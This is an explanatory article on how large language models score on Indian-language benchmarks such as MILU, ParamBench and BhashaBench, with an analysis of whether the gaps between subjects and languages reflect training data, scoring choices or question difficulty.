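# How language models perform across Indian languages and academic subjects, and what this suggests about their training data

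## What do these tests measure, and in which languages?

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from text and use them to write more text. They run assistants such as ChatGPT, which people use in dozens of languages. Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. The best-known benchmarks are in English and draw heavily on American schooling, so researchers in India have built others from Indian exams. Verma, Khan and colleagues (2024) collected past questions from more than 40 kinds of Indian public exam for *MILU*, the Multi-task Indic Language Understanding Benchmark. It has 79,617 multiple-choice questions in ten Indian languages and English, covering 41 subjects, such as history and physics, in eight broader domains, such as Arts and Humanities.

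The models Verma and colleagues tested generally did worse in Indian languages than in English. They also did worse on Indian humanities, social science and law than on science and technology. The researchers suspected that the models had learned from too little text about Indian culture.

### India's languages and their digital text

India's constitution lists 22 "scheduled" languages, which receive official recognition and support, and the 2011 census counted 121 languages with 10,000 or more speakers. About 78% of Indians speak an Indo-Aryan language, such as Hindi or Bengali, and about 20% speak a Dravidian one, such as Tamil or Telugu. Test-makers commonly call both families "Indic languages", although the two are unrelated. MILU covers none of the scheduled languages from smaller families, such as Santali (Austroasiatic) and Bodo (Sino-Tibetan).

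Digital text is spread very unevenly across Indian languages. For *BrahmicTokenizer-131K*, Shravan (2026) assembled 2.84 billion words of public training text in eleven of them. The table compares the amount of text in each language with its number of first-language speakers in the 2011 census.

| Language | Family | Script | First-language speakers in India (millions) | Words in Shravan's collection (millions) |
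|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Indo-Aryan | Devanagari | 528 | 754 |
| Bengali | Indo-Aryan | Bengali | 97 | 745 |
| Marathi | Indo-Aryan | Devanagari | 83 | 210 |
| Telugu | Dravidian | Telugu | 81 | 190 |
| Tamil | Dravidian | Tamil | 69 | 220 |
| Gujarati | Indo-Aryan | Gujarati | 55 | 291 |
| Kannada | Dravidian | Kannada | 44 | 103 |
| Odia | Indo-Aryan | Odia | 38 | 60 |
| Malayalam | Dravidian | Malayalam | 35 | 155 |
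| Punjabi | Indo-Aryan | Gurmukhi | 33 | 84 |
| Assamese | Indo-Aryan | Bengali | 15 | 28 |

Population explains only part of the variation in how much text each language has. Hindi has more than five times as many first-language speakers in India as Bengali, yet the two have almost the same amount of text in this collection (Bengali is also the language of Bangladesh). Researchers call a language high-resource or low-resource depending on how much digital text is available for training. Verma and colleagues classify Hindi, Bengali and English as high-resource.

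Only about 260,000 Indians reported English as their first language in 2011, but about 129 million spoke it as a first, second or third language, and universities and government use it heavily. As a result, a good deal of writing about India is in English, and a model could learn much about the country without reading any Hindi or Tamil.

### How a model acquires facts

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, software splits a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, into short pieces called tokens. The model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. The model acquires facts through these adjustments, not from someone entering them one at a time. If many documents name Bhubaneswar as the capital of Odisha, the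 adjustments make the model more likely to complete "The capital of Odisha is" with "Bhubaneswar".

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, directly measured how models learn facts during training. They had GPT-4 invent facts that no model could have seen before, including a history of the government of Mars. They then resumed the training of OLMo, a model with public training data, and in one version inserted the same passage ten times, 100 training steps apart. At every step they checked the probability the model gave to the correct ending of sentences about the invented facts. This probability jumped after each encounter with the passage, then fell while the model trained on other text. Each encounter produced a larger gain in a model with 7 billion parameters than in one with 1 billion, but earlier training on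 more text did not increase the gain.

Chang and colleagues concluded that a model acquires a fact when the small gains from repeated exposure outweigh what it forgets between exposures, which would explain why models do badly on facts that few documents mention. The training-data explanation for India's scores depends on this mechanism. But the experiment used invented English passages and fairly small models, so it doesn't show how many mentions a model would need to learn a real fact about an Indian state.

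Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, also treat languages unequally. Many developers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, the computer's basic units of storage, and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs together most often in a sample of text. Common English words end up as one token. A character in an Indian script takes three bytes, and if the sample held too little of that script, the bytes stay separate and each character takes three tokens. In Shravan's test, the French company Mistral's tokenizer split a 37-character Odia sentence meaning "Odia is the official language of Odisha state" into 99 tokens, while one that Shravan had adapted to Indian scripts split it into 21. Over a standard set of about 2,000 sentences, Mistral's tokenizer needed 1.27 tokens per word in English, 1.94 in Hindi and 18.18 in Odia. OpenAI's tokenizer for its open model GPT-OSS-120B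 needed only 6.79 in Odia, but that is still more than five times its own English figure.

Long token sequences take more computation to process and use up more of a model's limited input. They may also make a language harder to learn, so a model could score badly in Odia even if its training data contained every fact on the exam.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, called an instruction-tuned or "instruct" model, by training it further on instructions, people's preferences between answers, or problems with checkable solutions. A model may be weak on Indian law because its pretraining corpus held little about the subject, or because post-training gave it little practice in answering such questions.

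### Scoring a multiple-choice test

MILU's questions have at most four options. Blind guessing among four options earns 25% on average, the chance level. Evaluators determine a model's answer in one of two ways.

If they have access to the model's probabilities, they can compare the options directly. For a question *x* and an option *a* made up of the tokens *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, they add up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

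log P(*a* | *x*) = log P(*a*₁ | *x*) + log P(*a*₂ | *x*, *a*₁) + …

The option with the highest total log-probability counts as the model's answer. Each additional token lowers the total, which puts long options at a disadvantage, so some evaluators divide by the option's length. Others label the options A to D and compare only the probabilities of the letters.

The alternative is to let the model write a reply and have software pick out the answer. This can fail for trivial reasons. In an example from *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a model writes "The correct answer is (c)" and gets no credit because the software could not extract the letter. Evaluators often have no choice, though, because many companies that sell access to their models hide the probabilities, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language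 Models*. Verma and colleagues therefore used probabilities for the open models and written answers for commercial ones such as GPT-4o.

The number of solved examples given to the model also varied. A zero-shot test gives the model only the question, while a few-shot test first gives it a few solved questions, up to five in MILU. Examples help a base model recognise the task, and the base models in MILU improved with more of them. Instruction-tuned models often stagnated or got worse.

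Such choices can move a score more than a real difference in knowledge would. Biderman and colleagues gave several models a set of school science questions in two formats. Mistral-7B got 50% right when it rated each answer text without seeing the alternatives, and 72% with lettered options. Falcon-7B fell from 40% to 26%, which is about chance. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats lettered options as suitable for larger models but not for small base models. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) scored six Norwegian models under two reasonable-looking set-ups and got largely opposite rankings.

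MILU's main results compare zero-shot written answers from commercial models with probability scores from open models, which are mostly five-shot. Part of the gap between GPT-4o and an open model therefore comes from the difference in procedure. Comparing one model's scores in law and science is more reliable because both subjects were tested the same way.

To measure how far a model has got beyond guessing, we can subtract the chance level from its score and divide by the difference between 100% and the chance level. When chance is 25%, a score of 40% is (40 − 25) / 75, or a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score. A model that scores near 25% on everything cannot show a gap between subjects, whatever its training data contained. Verma and colleagues aimed for at least 100 questions per subject in each language and capped the number at 500. With 100 questions, a score of 50% has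 a margin of error of roughly ten points either way.

### Native and translated questions

For years the usual way to test a model in Hindi was to translate an English benchmark, most often MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which covers 57 subjects from anatomy to US history. Translation does not change what the questions are about. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had annotators review 2,850 MMLU questions, and the annotators marked 28% as requiring knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the cultural labels, 86.5% were Western and 4% South Asian, and of the questions that depend on geography, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. The share of culturally specific questions was 68% in the humanities and about 3% in science and mathematics. A Hindi translation of MMLU's humanities section therefore largely tests Western knowledge, and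 a model could do very well on it while knowing very little about India.

Verma and colleagues illustrate the difference by pairing questions from MMLU with similar ones from MILU. One MMLU question is about the principle that the US Supreme Court established in *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case that gave American judges the power to strike down laws. The matching MILU question is about a decision made on 24 November 2001 by the government of Maharashtra, the state that includes Mumbai, which had large effects on education. Both require a model to recall public history. Many English-language textbooks and law sites discuss the first, but the second probably appears in few documents outside India.

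Other pairs contrast less sharply. One pairs an MMLU problem about the gravity acting on the Space Shuttle with a MILU question about which waves FASTag, India's electronic toll system, uses. Someone who knows what FASTag is, or guesses it from the mention of toll gates, needs only general knowledge of radio tags to answer. A third MILU question gives Shyam's monthly income as 12,000 rupees and his savings as 1,200, and asks for his savings and spending as percentages. Answering it requires no knowledge of India. Because MILU mixes culturally specific questions with ordinary school questions in an Indian setting, a low overall score does not by itself show a lack of knowledge about India.

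*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared 29 models' scores on machine-translated MMLU with their scores on tests originally written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. On Swedish university entrance and professional exams, the two rankings of models agreed closely (0.89 on a scale where 1 means identical order). On a test of facts about Sweden, agreement fell to 0.51, and the translated score added no significant information beyond a model's size and its reading ability in Swedish. The Sweden test was also the only one with free written answers, which may explain part of the drop. On a Norwegian quiz full of local culture, however, agreement was 0.85. Strong models tend to do well across tests, so a translated test can put models in roughly the right order, but it cannot measure how many local facts the best model lacks.

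MILU itself is partly translated. Where a language had too few questions on a subject, Verma and colleagues took some from their English set and had GPT-4o translate them. These questions came from Indian exams, so they don't import American content, but they are less likely to cover topics particular to one state. Translations make up 25% of the whole benchmark, but the share varies widely by language: under 1% in Hindi, about 18% in Marathi and Telugu, 24% in Bengali, Tamil and Kannada, 57% in Gujarati, 69% in Odia, 78% in Malayalam and 83% in Punjabi. Comparing Hindi with Punjabi on MILU therefore also means comparing mostly native questions with mostly translated ones.

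Scores on fully native tests can be hard to compare across languages. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a benchmark of 2,278 questions that 261 Indian experts wrote in twelve languages, including English and Hinglish, the everyday mixture of Hindi and English. OpenAI warns against using the scores to rank languages because the questions differ between languages and may be harder in some than in others.

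### Two gaps and one proposed explanation

Scores in the MILU study varied by language and subject. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, got about 82% right in English and 70% in Odia. Scores were lower in Indian arts, society and law than in science and technology. Verma and colleagues wrote that this gap between subjects suggests the training corpora "lack sufficient culturally specific data". They inferred this from the scores without inspecting the corpora, and called for training data that represent all cultures and languages more fairly.

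Their call covers two kinds of missing text, which should affect test scores differently. If a model was trained on too little text in Odia, its Odia scores should be lower in every subject, including chemistry, unless it can apply what it learned in English, which researchers call cross-lingual transfer. Too little text about India should lower scores on Indian history and law, even when the questions are in English.

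## Do models score lower on Indian humanities and law than on science?

Some models do, but not all. Verma and colleagues reported the gap as a general pattern among open models, whose parameters anyone can download. But the scores they published for each of MILU's 41 subjects show that two of the strongest open models they tested differ sharply. On the same questions in Indian languages, Google's Gemma 2 scored much lower on law than on science, while Meta's Llama 3.1 scored higher on law. The size of the gap also depends on which subjects count as science and on how hard the questions were, and MILU has no record of how human candidates did on them.

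### From exam papers to 41 subjects

Verma and colleagues, who presented MILU at the language-technology conference NAACL in 2025, collected more than 150,000 questions from over 1,500 exams, using websites that publish past papers. Most of the exams select people for government jobs. The national exams include those of the railways, the Intelligence Bureau and the Union Public Service Commission, which recruits senior civil servants. The state exams include civil service exams in Maharashtra, Odisha and Tamil Nadu, and recruitment tests for police forces and metro systems. State exams supply much of the local material because they cover the state's affairs and emphasise its official language.

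The researchers dropped questions that had images, reading passages or more than four options. Software then removed duplicates and questions in the wrong language, and people checked samples.

Only about 45% of the questions came with a topic label. For the rest, the researchers translated each question into English and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to name its topic. This left them with about 20,000 labels, many of them overlapping. They used another model to convert each label into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a clustering algorithm to sort similar labels into 50 groups. They then reviewed the groups by hand, merged related ones into 41 subjects and arranged the subjects in eight domains. The subject labels are therefore approximate. For instance, a question about the history of India's railways could fall under either History or Transportation and Logistics.

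The number of questions per subject varies widely between languages. Hindi has about 500 in each of 21 subjects, while Punjabi has about 100 in every subject.

MILU also contained faulty questions. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), by the chipmaker NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, the Indian research group that built MILU, describes an audit that removed 3,567 questions and repaired 751, together about 5% of the test. More than 2,200 of the removed questions were incomplete. Others referred to a missing chart or passage, or offered the same option twice. Three models each scored 1.4 to 1.6 points higher on the corrected version, MILU-1.5, and the gains were larger in languages where the audit had fixed more questions. Differences of a point or two on the original test therefore mean little.

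### Scores by language

The table gives some of the 2024 results, in per cent correct. The last column leaves out English, which the MILU paper's averages include.

| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Odia | Average of ten Indian languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.8 | 78.6 | 77.6 | 70.2 | 70.1 | 74.0 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 76.9 | 70.6 | 68.8 | 66.0 | 62.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.6 | 67.0 | 67.4 | 60.7 | 57.5 | 63.3 |
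| Gemma-2-27B | 74.8 | 64.3 | 63.5 | 58.6 | 44.9 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.5 | 63.1 | 60.7 | 50.8 | 47.3 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.8 | 56.2 | 53.1 | 50.1 | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 42.7 | 37.9 | 36.3 | 32.9 | 36.6 |

GPT-4o averaged 74.7% over all eleven languages, the best result in the study. Stronger models lost less accuracy outside English. GPT-4o's average in the Indian languages was about 8 points below its English score, while Llama-3.1-8B's was 23 points below. Gemma-2-9B fell from 69.8% in English to 40.4% in Odia. On a scale where guessing scores 0% and a perfect score is 100%, that is a drop from about 60% to about 21%. The smallest models already scored close to chance in English, so they could not drop much further. Llama-3.2-1B got 34% in English and between 24.5% and 27% in every Indian language, which is no better than guessing.

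Verma and colleagues noted that models did better in high-resource languages and scored low in agglutinative languages such as Tamil and Telugu, which build long words by joining endings to a stem. The second pattern doesn't hold for Kannada, another agglutinative Dravidian language. Llama-3.1-70B scored 68.4% in Kannada, its best result in any Indian language, and GPT-4o scored higher in Kannada than in Marathi or Gujarati.

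Comparisons between models need some care because the testing procedure varied. Llama-3.1-405B averaged 59.3%, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-70B averaged 64.4%, but the researchers gave the larger model no solved examples and the smaller one five. Examples helped the smaller model considerably, raising its score in Hindi physics from 45.6% with none to 67.0% with five.

### Scores since 2024

Open models have since passed GPT-4o's result. The NVIDIA and AI4Bharat paper reports zero-shot scores on MILU-1.5 for ten of them. NVIDIA's own Nemotron-3.5-Super-120B came first with 90.1%, followed by Google's Gemma-4-31B with 87.6%. Sarvam-105B, from the Indian company Sarvam AI, scored 84.4%, less than the smaller Gemma model. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, released in 2025, scored 78.7%. Eight of the ten scored more than 3 points above GPT-4o's old average, so cleaning the questions can't explain their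 lead.

All ten models still did better in English than in the average Indian language, although the strongest had narrowed the gap considerably. The best open model now gets about one in ten MILU questions wrong, where GPT-4o got one in four wrong. The results table gives only one MILU score per model, so it doesn't show whether the remaining errors are concentrated in Indian history and law.

Part of the improvement may have little to do with pretraining. In separate experiments in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, apparently in its base version, scored about 65% on the original MILU. The instruction-tuned version scored 85.6% on MILU-1.5. Cleaning the test raised the tuned model's score by only about 1.5 points, so most of the other 19 points probably came from instruction tuning or differences in how the researchers ran the two tests.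 A base model's MILU score may therefore understate what the model learned in pretraining.

Indian developers have published few scores that add to this evidence. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), Sarvam AI reported a MILU result for its 30-billion-parameter model, and the BharatGen project reported one for PARAM-1. Sarvam AI reported only a test of human preferences for Sarvam-105B, and Krutrim-2's developer reported results on a different benchmark, BharatBench. No Indic test has become a common standard among the country's main developers. The 2024 tables remain the most detailed MILU evidence on scores by subject.

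### Recalculating the domain scores

Verma and colleagues wrote that open models do poorly in "domains specific to Indian culture" (Arts and Humanities, Social Sciences, and Law and Governance) and better in science and technology. The training-data explanation depends on this gap, and readers can use the paper's subject tables to check whether it exists.

In Hindi, with five solved examples, whether Llama-3.1-70B scored lower on humanities and law than on science depended on the subjects compared. It got 76.8% in Law and Ethics and 74.8% in History, above its 67.0% in Physics, 53.4% in Engineering and 52.4% in Computer Science. But it also got 78.0% in Biology and 76.5% in Chemistry, above its 63.9% in Literature and Linguistics, 63.6% in Music and Performing Arts and 59.0% in Architecture and Design.

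For a fairer check, the next table averages the five-shot scores of every subject in each domain, weighting subjects equally. It uses the list of subjects by domain that Verma and colleagues published with MILU's code. The table covers the base model Llama-3.1-70B and the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-27B.

| Domain (number of subjects) | Llama, English | Llama, ten Indian languages | Gemma, English | Gemma, ten Indian languages |
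|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Medicine (2) | 84.8 | 70.9 | 84.8 | 65.0 |
| Law and Governance (4) | 77.2 | 68.9 | 75.9 | 53.5 |
| Environmental Sciences (4) | 77.0 | 64.6 | 76.0 | 55.3 |
| Engineering and Technology (6) | 74.7 | 63.4 | 74.7 | 57.1 |
| Arts and Humanities (9) | 76.2 | 62.7 | 73.4 | 50.0 |
| Mathematics and Sciences (6) | 73.5 | 62.5 | 76.1 | 61.3 |
| Business Studies (3) | 70.0 | 62.3 | 70.2 | 55.4 |
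| Social Sciences (7) | 75.1 | 62.1 | 72.6 | 51.5 |

Llama does not score lower on Indian humanities and law than on science. Law and Governance is its second-best domain in both columns, and its average there is higher than in Mathematics and Sciences in all eleven languages, by 2 points in Gujarati to 14 in Bengali. Its Arts and Humanities score is level with its science score in the Indian languages and slightly higher in English. The result also holds when subjects are weighted by their number of questions. In Hindi, this weighting widens the lead of law over science from 6 points to 10.

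Gemma scored lower on humanities and law than on science in the Indian languages. It averaged 61.3% in Mathematics and Sciences, 53.5% in Law and Governance, 51.5% in Social Sciences and 50.0% in Arts and Humanities. It scored higher in science than in law in nine of the ten languages and tied in Bengali. The gap was widest in Odia, where it scored 54% in science and 38% in law. On the English questions, which also come from Indian exams, Gemma's averages for science and law were almost identical.

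Instruction tuning is unlikely to explain the contrast, even though one of these models is instruction-tuned and the other is a base model. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B, tested in Hindi without examples, also scored higher in law (64.4%) than in science (57.6%).

### Two models on the same questions

The subject scores for the base version of Gemma-2-27B allow a cleaner comparison because both models are base models and answered the same questions after five solved examples. For both, the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer options.

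| Subject | Llama, English | Gemma, English | Llama, ten Indian languages | Gemma, ten Indian languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 78.2 | 81.4 | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Law and Ethics | 80.4 | 78.2 | 70.7 | 63.7 |
| Politics and Governance | 71.5 | 70.7 | 67.2 | 58.5 |
| History | 70.3 | 70.3 | 71.0 | 59.5 |

On the English questions, the two models score within about 3 points of each other in all four subjects, with identical scores in history. In the Indian languages, they still tie in physics, but Llama leads by 7 points in law, 9 in politics and more than 11 in history.

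Harder history questions could lower both models' scores, but they can't by themselves explain why only Gemma did worse in history than in physics, so some difference between the models must matter too. Llama-3.1-70B has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma, and Chang and colleagues found that a larger model gained more from each exposure to a new fact. Meta and Google also trained on different collections of text, and Meta may have used more Indian material. Either difference, or both, could explain the scores.

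The English and Indian-language questions are largely different, so Gemma's lower scores on Indian history in Hindi and Telugu don't establish that it knows the facts but can't retrieve them in those languages. The Indian-language sets include items from state exams, which may cover local events that the English set leaves out.

### Which subjects count as science?

Scores vary much more within domains than between them. Llama's domain averages in the Indian languages range from 62% to 71%. Its subject averages in Mathematics and Sciences range from 45% (Logical Reasoning) to 77% (Astronomy and Astrophysics), and those in Arts and Humanities range from 47% (Language Studies) to 73% (Religion and Spirituality). A few unusual subjects can therefore determine which domain scores highest.

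Logical Reasoning and Computer Science lower the science average. Llama scored only 50% and 53% on them even in English, so its low scores on these subjects can't come mainly from the Indian languages. Its average for the other four sciences (astronomy, biology, chemistry and physics) is 70.1% in the Indian languages, which is 7 points above Arts and Humanities but only 1 point above Law and Governance. In English, the four sciences average 84.3%, which is 8 points above Arts and Humanities and 7 above Law and Governance. Part of the claim therefore holds for Llama if science means the natural sciences. For the instruction-tuned Gemma, leaving out the same two subjects widens science's lead over Arts and Humanities in the Indian languages from 11 points to 17.

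The scoring method may especially lower scores on questions that require calculation or reasoning. When evaluators compare the probabilities of the answer options, the model has to choose without writing anything down. That is reasonable for "Bakelite is what type of polymer?", an English item from Verma and colleagues that requires recall of a single fact. It makes a percentage problem or a logic puzzle harder, because a person would work through these in several steps on paper. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that letting models write out their reasoning might give different results. If it raised scores mainly in engineering, physics and logic, a gap between science and law could open without any change in the models' knowledge of India.

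Language Studies, by contrast, lowers the humanities average. Llama scored 82.0% on the subject in English and 47.1% in the Indian languages, a far larger drop than in history or religion. Its questions presumably test the grammar and vocabulary of the exam's language, so a low score would reflect a weak command of Tamil or Bengali rather than ignorance of Indian culture.

The boundaries of the domains are also uncertain, because the MILU paper and the list published with its code group subjects differently. The paper describes Social Sciences as covering history, geography and politics. The list puts history in Arts and Humanities, geography in Environmental Sciences, and politics in Law and Governance, while its Social Sciences domain includes Sports and Recreation, one of Llama's best subjects. Adding the three subjects to Social Sciences raises its average in the Indian languages from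 62.1% to 64.1% for Llama and from 51.5% to 52.5% for the instruction-tuned Gemma. Neither change reverses the main result, but Llama's average moves from just below the sciences to just above them.

### How much could be chance?

A benchmark contains only a sample of the questions an examiner could ask, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. If a model answers a proportion *p* of *n* questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is about

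1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a model answers 60% of 100 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 9.6 percentage points either way. With 500 questions, it is 4.3 points. The margin for the difference between two scores is larger because both scores are uncertain. It is about 14 points for two subjects with 100 questions each and about 6 points for two with 500 each.

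In Hindi, most of the main subjects have enough questions for a reasonably firm comparison. Llama scores 9.8 points higher in Law and Ethics than in Physics, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The scores of 76.8% in law and 76.5% in chemistry are too close to separate. So are Llama's Punjabi scores of 78% in History and 73% in Chemistry, because each subject in Punjabi has only about 100 questions.

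Picking out striking pairs of subjects makes the problem worse. The 41 subjects form 820 pairs, and even if a model were equally good at every subject, about 40 pairs would show a difference beyond the 95% margin. Averages over whole domains or over ten languages have smaller margins because they include many more questions. For example, Llama's history average in the Indian languages has a margin of about 2 points, far less than its lead over Gemma.

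Sampling error matters most for the models that developers had adapted to a single Indian language. Verma and colleagues tested 16 of these, most of which scored about the same as the English model they were adapted from. They scored each model in eight domains and reported that the models generally did worse in the humanities and social sciences than in science and technology. But 14 of the 16 averaged between 22.9% and 29.2%, and blind guessing would score about 25%. A model that is mostly guessing will score higher in some domains than in others by chance.

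Nine of the 16 models scored higher in Science than in Arts and Humanities, and seven scored lower, which is close to an even split and so close to what chance would produce. A Malayalam model had one of the largest gaps, with 27.6% in Science and 23.3% in Arts and Humanities, but even that is within the margin of error for the number of Malayalam questions.

AryaBhatta, a Hindi model adapted from Google's Gemma, is the only one of the 16 models that clearly scored lower on humanities than on science. It averaged 40.1% overall, with 41.3% in Science and 35.7% in Arts and Humanities. There are more than 2,600 Hindi questions in each of these domains, so a difference of more than 5 points is very unlikely to be chance. The other 15 models provide little evidence either way.

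### The questions may not be equally hard

MILU gives no human score for each subject, so its results can't show whether a model is unusually good or bad at a subject compared with people. For example, a model that gets 65% in both history and physics is unusually good at history if human candidates average 45% on the history questions and 75% on the physics ones, but unusually bad at it if those averages are reversed. The exams also differ widely in purpose. Politics and Governance can include questions from recruitment exams for both police constables and senior civil servants, and one exam may be much harder than the other.

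Llama's results in politics suggest how much the choice of questions could matter. The researchers added translated questions only to bring small subjects up to 100, so where a language has well over 100 questions in a subject, they should all be native. The table compares politics and physics in the six Indian languages that have well over 100 questions in both.

| Language | Politics and Governance | Physics |
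|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 79.6 | 69.8 |
| Kannada | 76.1 | 71.6 |
| Hindi | 74.5 | 67.0 |
| Tamil | 61.8 | 63.8 |
| Marathi | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| Telugu | 57.1 | 67.6 |

Llama's physics scores vary by only 8 points across the six languages, while its politics scores vary by more than 22. In Marathi and Telugu, it scored at least 10 points lower in politics than in physics, which fits the claim that models do worse on Indian humanities than on science. In Bengali, Kannada and Hindi, it scored higher in politics.

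Physics is much the same everywhere, but a politics exam in Maharashtra may cover that state's local government, while one in West Bengal may cover only the national constitution. The model may have learned less about politics in some states, or the Marathi and Telugu exams may contain more obscure questions. The amount of text in each language doesn't explain the order of the scores. In Shravan's collection, Kannada has only about half as many words as Marathi, Telugu or Tamil, but Llama scores much higher on politics in Kannada.

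To tell whether low scores reflect harder questions or missing knowledge, researchers would need to know how exam candidates did on each question, or have people with suitable schooling answer a sample. They could also label each question as national or local and as recall or reasoning. That would let them compare recall questions about local councils with recall questions about physics, without mixing in reasoning questions.

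### Languages with different questions

The mix of native and translated questions also makes scores harder to compare between languages. Most of the Punjabi and Malayalam questions are translations from English, while almost all the Hindi ones are native.

This may help explain why Llama-3.1-70B averaged higher in Punjabi (64.6%) than in Marathi (62.2%), Tamil (60.7%) or Telugu (60.6%), even though Punjabi has less than half as much text as any of these in Shravan's collection. Roughly three quarters or more of the questions in the other three languages are native, and these may include more local material. Llama's higher score in Punjabi could therefore reflect easier questions rather than a better command of the language.

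Translation errors can also lower a score. The 2026 audit found translation defects in 1,007 questions, equal to about 5% of all the translated questions. It repaired 482 and dropped 525. A model may get a garbled question wrong even if it would have answered a clear translation correctly. Translation may instead have helped GPT-4o, because Verma and colleagues tested it on translations it had written, and it may handle its own phrasing better than other models do.

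## Which Indian subjects are hardest for models?

Indian classical music has the lowest scores in the most detailed comparison of subjects. Ayurveda, an Indian system of traditional medicine, also has low scores. Law ranks near the bottom of one test and at or near the top of another, even though similar models get similar scores on both.

### Twenty-one subjects in Hindi

*ParamBench* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) contains 17,275 Hindi questions in 21 subjects, from archaeology to yoga. Most come from the 2012–2018 papers of UGC-NET, the national exam for people who want to teach at Indian universities or start a PhD. The rest come from the civil service exam. Software extracted the text from the scanned exam papers, annotators corrected its mistakes, and a subject expert checked the answer keys. The researchers tested 16 open models zero-shot, asking for the letter of the right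 option.

Google's Gemma3-27B had the best overall score, 56.4%. The table shows its percentage of correct answers in ten of the 21 subjects, alongside those of a smaller Gemma model and Meta's larger Llama-3.3-70B. Rabindra Sangeet consists of the songs of the Bengali writer Rabindranath Tagore, and Karnatak music is the classical music of southern India.

| Subject | Gemma3-4B | Gemma3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
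|---|---|---|---|
| Current Affairs | 70.7 | 90.0 | 90.2 |
| Comparative Religion | 50.2 | 70.3 | 68.9 |
| Sociology | 42.7 | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| Economics | 39.4 | 56.3 | 54.6 |
| History | 34.9 | 52.0 | 49.9 |
| Law | 36.2 | 48.2 | 48.5 |
| Rabindra Sangeet | 31.3 | 36.9 | 32.2 |
| Music | 28.2 | 36.3 | 35.8 |
| Percussion Instruments | 34.9 | 35.9 | 33.7 |
| Karnatak Music | 31.4 | 33.5 | 34.4 |

The subjects average about 820 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Gemma3-27B's 48.2% in law is therefore hard to separate from its 51.2% in drama and theatre, but it is clearly below the model's sociology score and above its music score.

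None of the 16 models reached 37% in any of the four music subjects. Adjusted for guessing, Gemma3-27B's scores are 87% in current affairs, 31% in law and between 11% and 16% in the music subjects. Someone could know a good deal about Indian music and still get two of the sample questions wrong, one on the chronological order of four music treatises and the other on that of four musicians.

Larger models did little better in music. Gemma3-27B, which has nearly seven times as many parameters as Gemma3-4B, scored 20 points higher in sociology, 17 in history and 12 in law, but only 4 points higher on average in the four music subjects. Chang and colleagues found that a larger model learns more from each encounter with a fact, so extra size should help little when the training text rarely mentions the facts being tested. The small gains in music fit that explanation, but faulty questions could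 also cause them, since a wrong answer key limits the scores of models of any size.

Models may score high on current affairs because the questions are old. By the time a model is trained in 2024, many articles have covered a topic that was in the news in 2014. Maheshwari and colleagues likewise attribute the scores to broad coverage in the training data.

ParamBench doesn't cover the natural sciences, so it can't show whether models know Indian humanities less well than science. Some of its questions also aren't about India. One archaeology question is about which pottery tradition belongs to the period of the Mahabharata, an ancient Indian epic, but another is about how researchers work out what people did with Stone Age tools, and a philosophy question tests formal logic. The exam's postgraduate level is therefore part of the reason scores are low.

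Question format explains little of the spread in subject scores for the best model, Gemma3-27B. It did best on judging a statement and a proposed reason for it (60.5%) and worst on putting items in order (50.1%). That 10-point gap is small compared with the 56 points between its scores on current affairs and Karnatak music. Format mattered more to Llama-3.3-70B, which scored 61.8% on statements with reasons and 41.9% on matching two lists, but its subject scores still varied by 58 points. The published tables don't break down each subject by format, so an unusual mix of formats could still account for a few points in some subjects.

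### Law near the top

*BHASHABENCH V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result for law. The benchmark has 74,166 questions, 52,494 in English and 21,672 in Hindi, from more than 40 exams in agriculture, law, finance and Ayurveda. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent for five of the models, with English before the slash and Hindi after it.

| Model | Law | Agriculture | Finance | Ayurveda |
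|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 80.2 / 68.6 | 74.6 / 64.1 | 63.7 / 56.3 | 60.3 / 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.8 / 71.0 | 75.3 / 65.2 | 57.3 / 49.8 | 62.8 / 54.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.7 / 62.9 | 71.4 / 60.3 | 74.1 / 64.2 | 55.6 / 48.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.8 / 46.8 | 62.9 / 45.0 | 63.5 / 57.0 | 51.4 / 37.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 64.9 / 51.8 | 59.8 / 50.4 | 47.8 / 41.2 | 50.7 / 42.3 |

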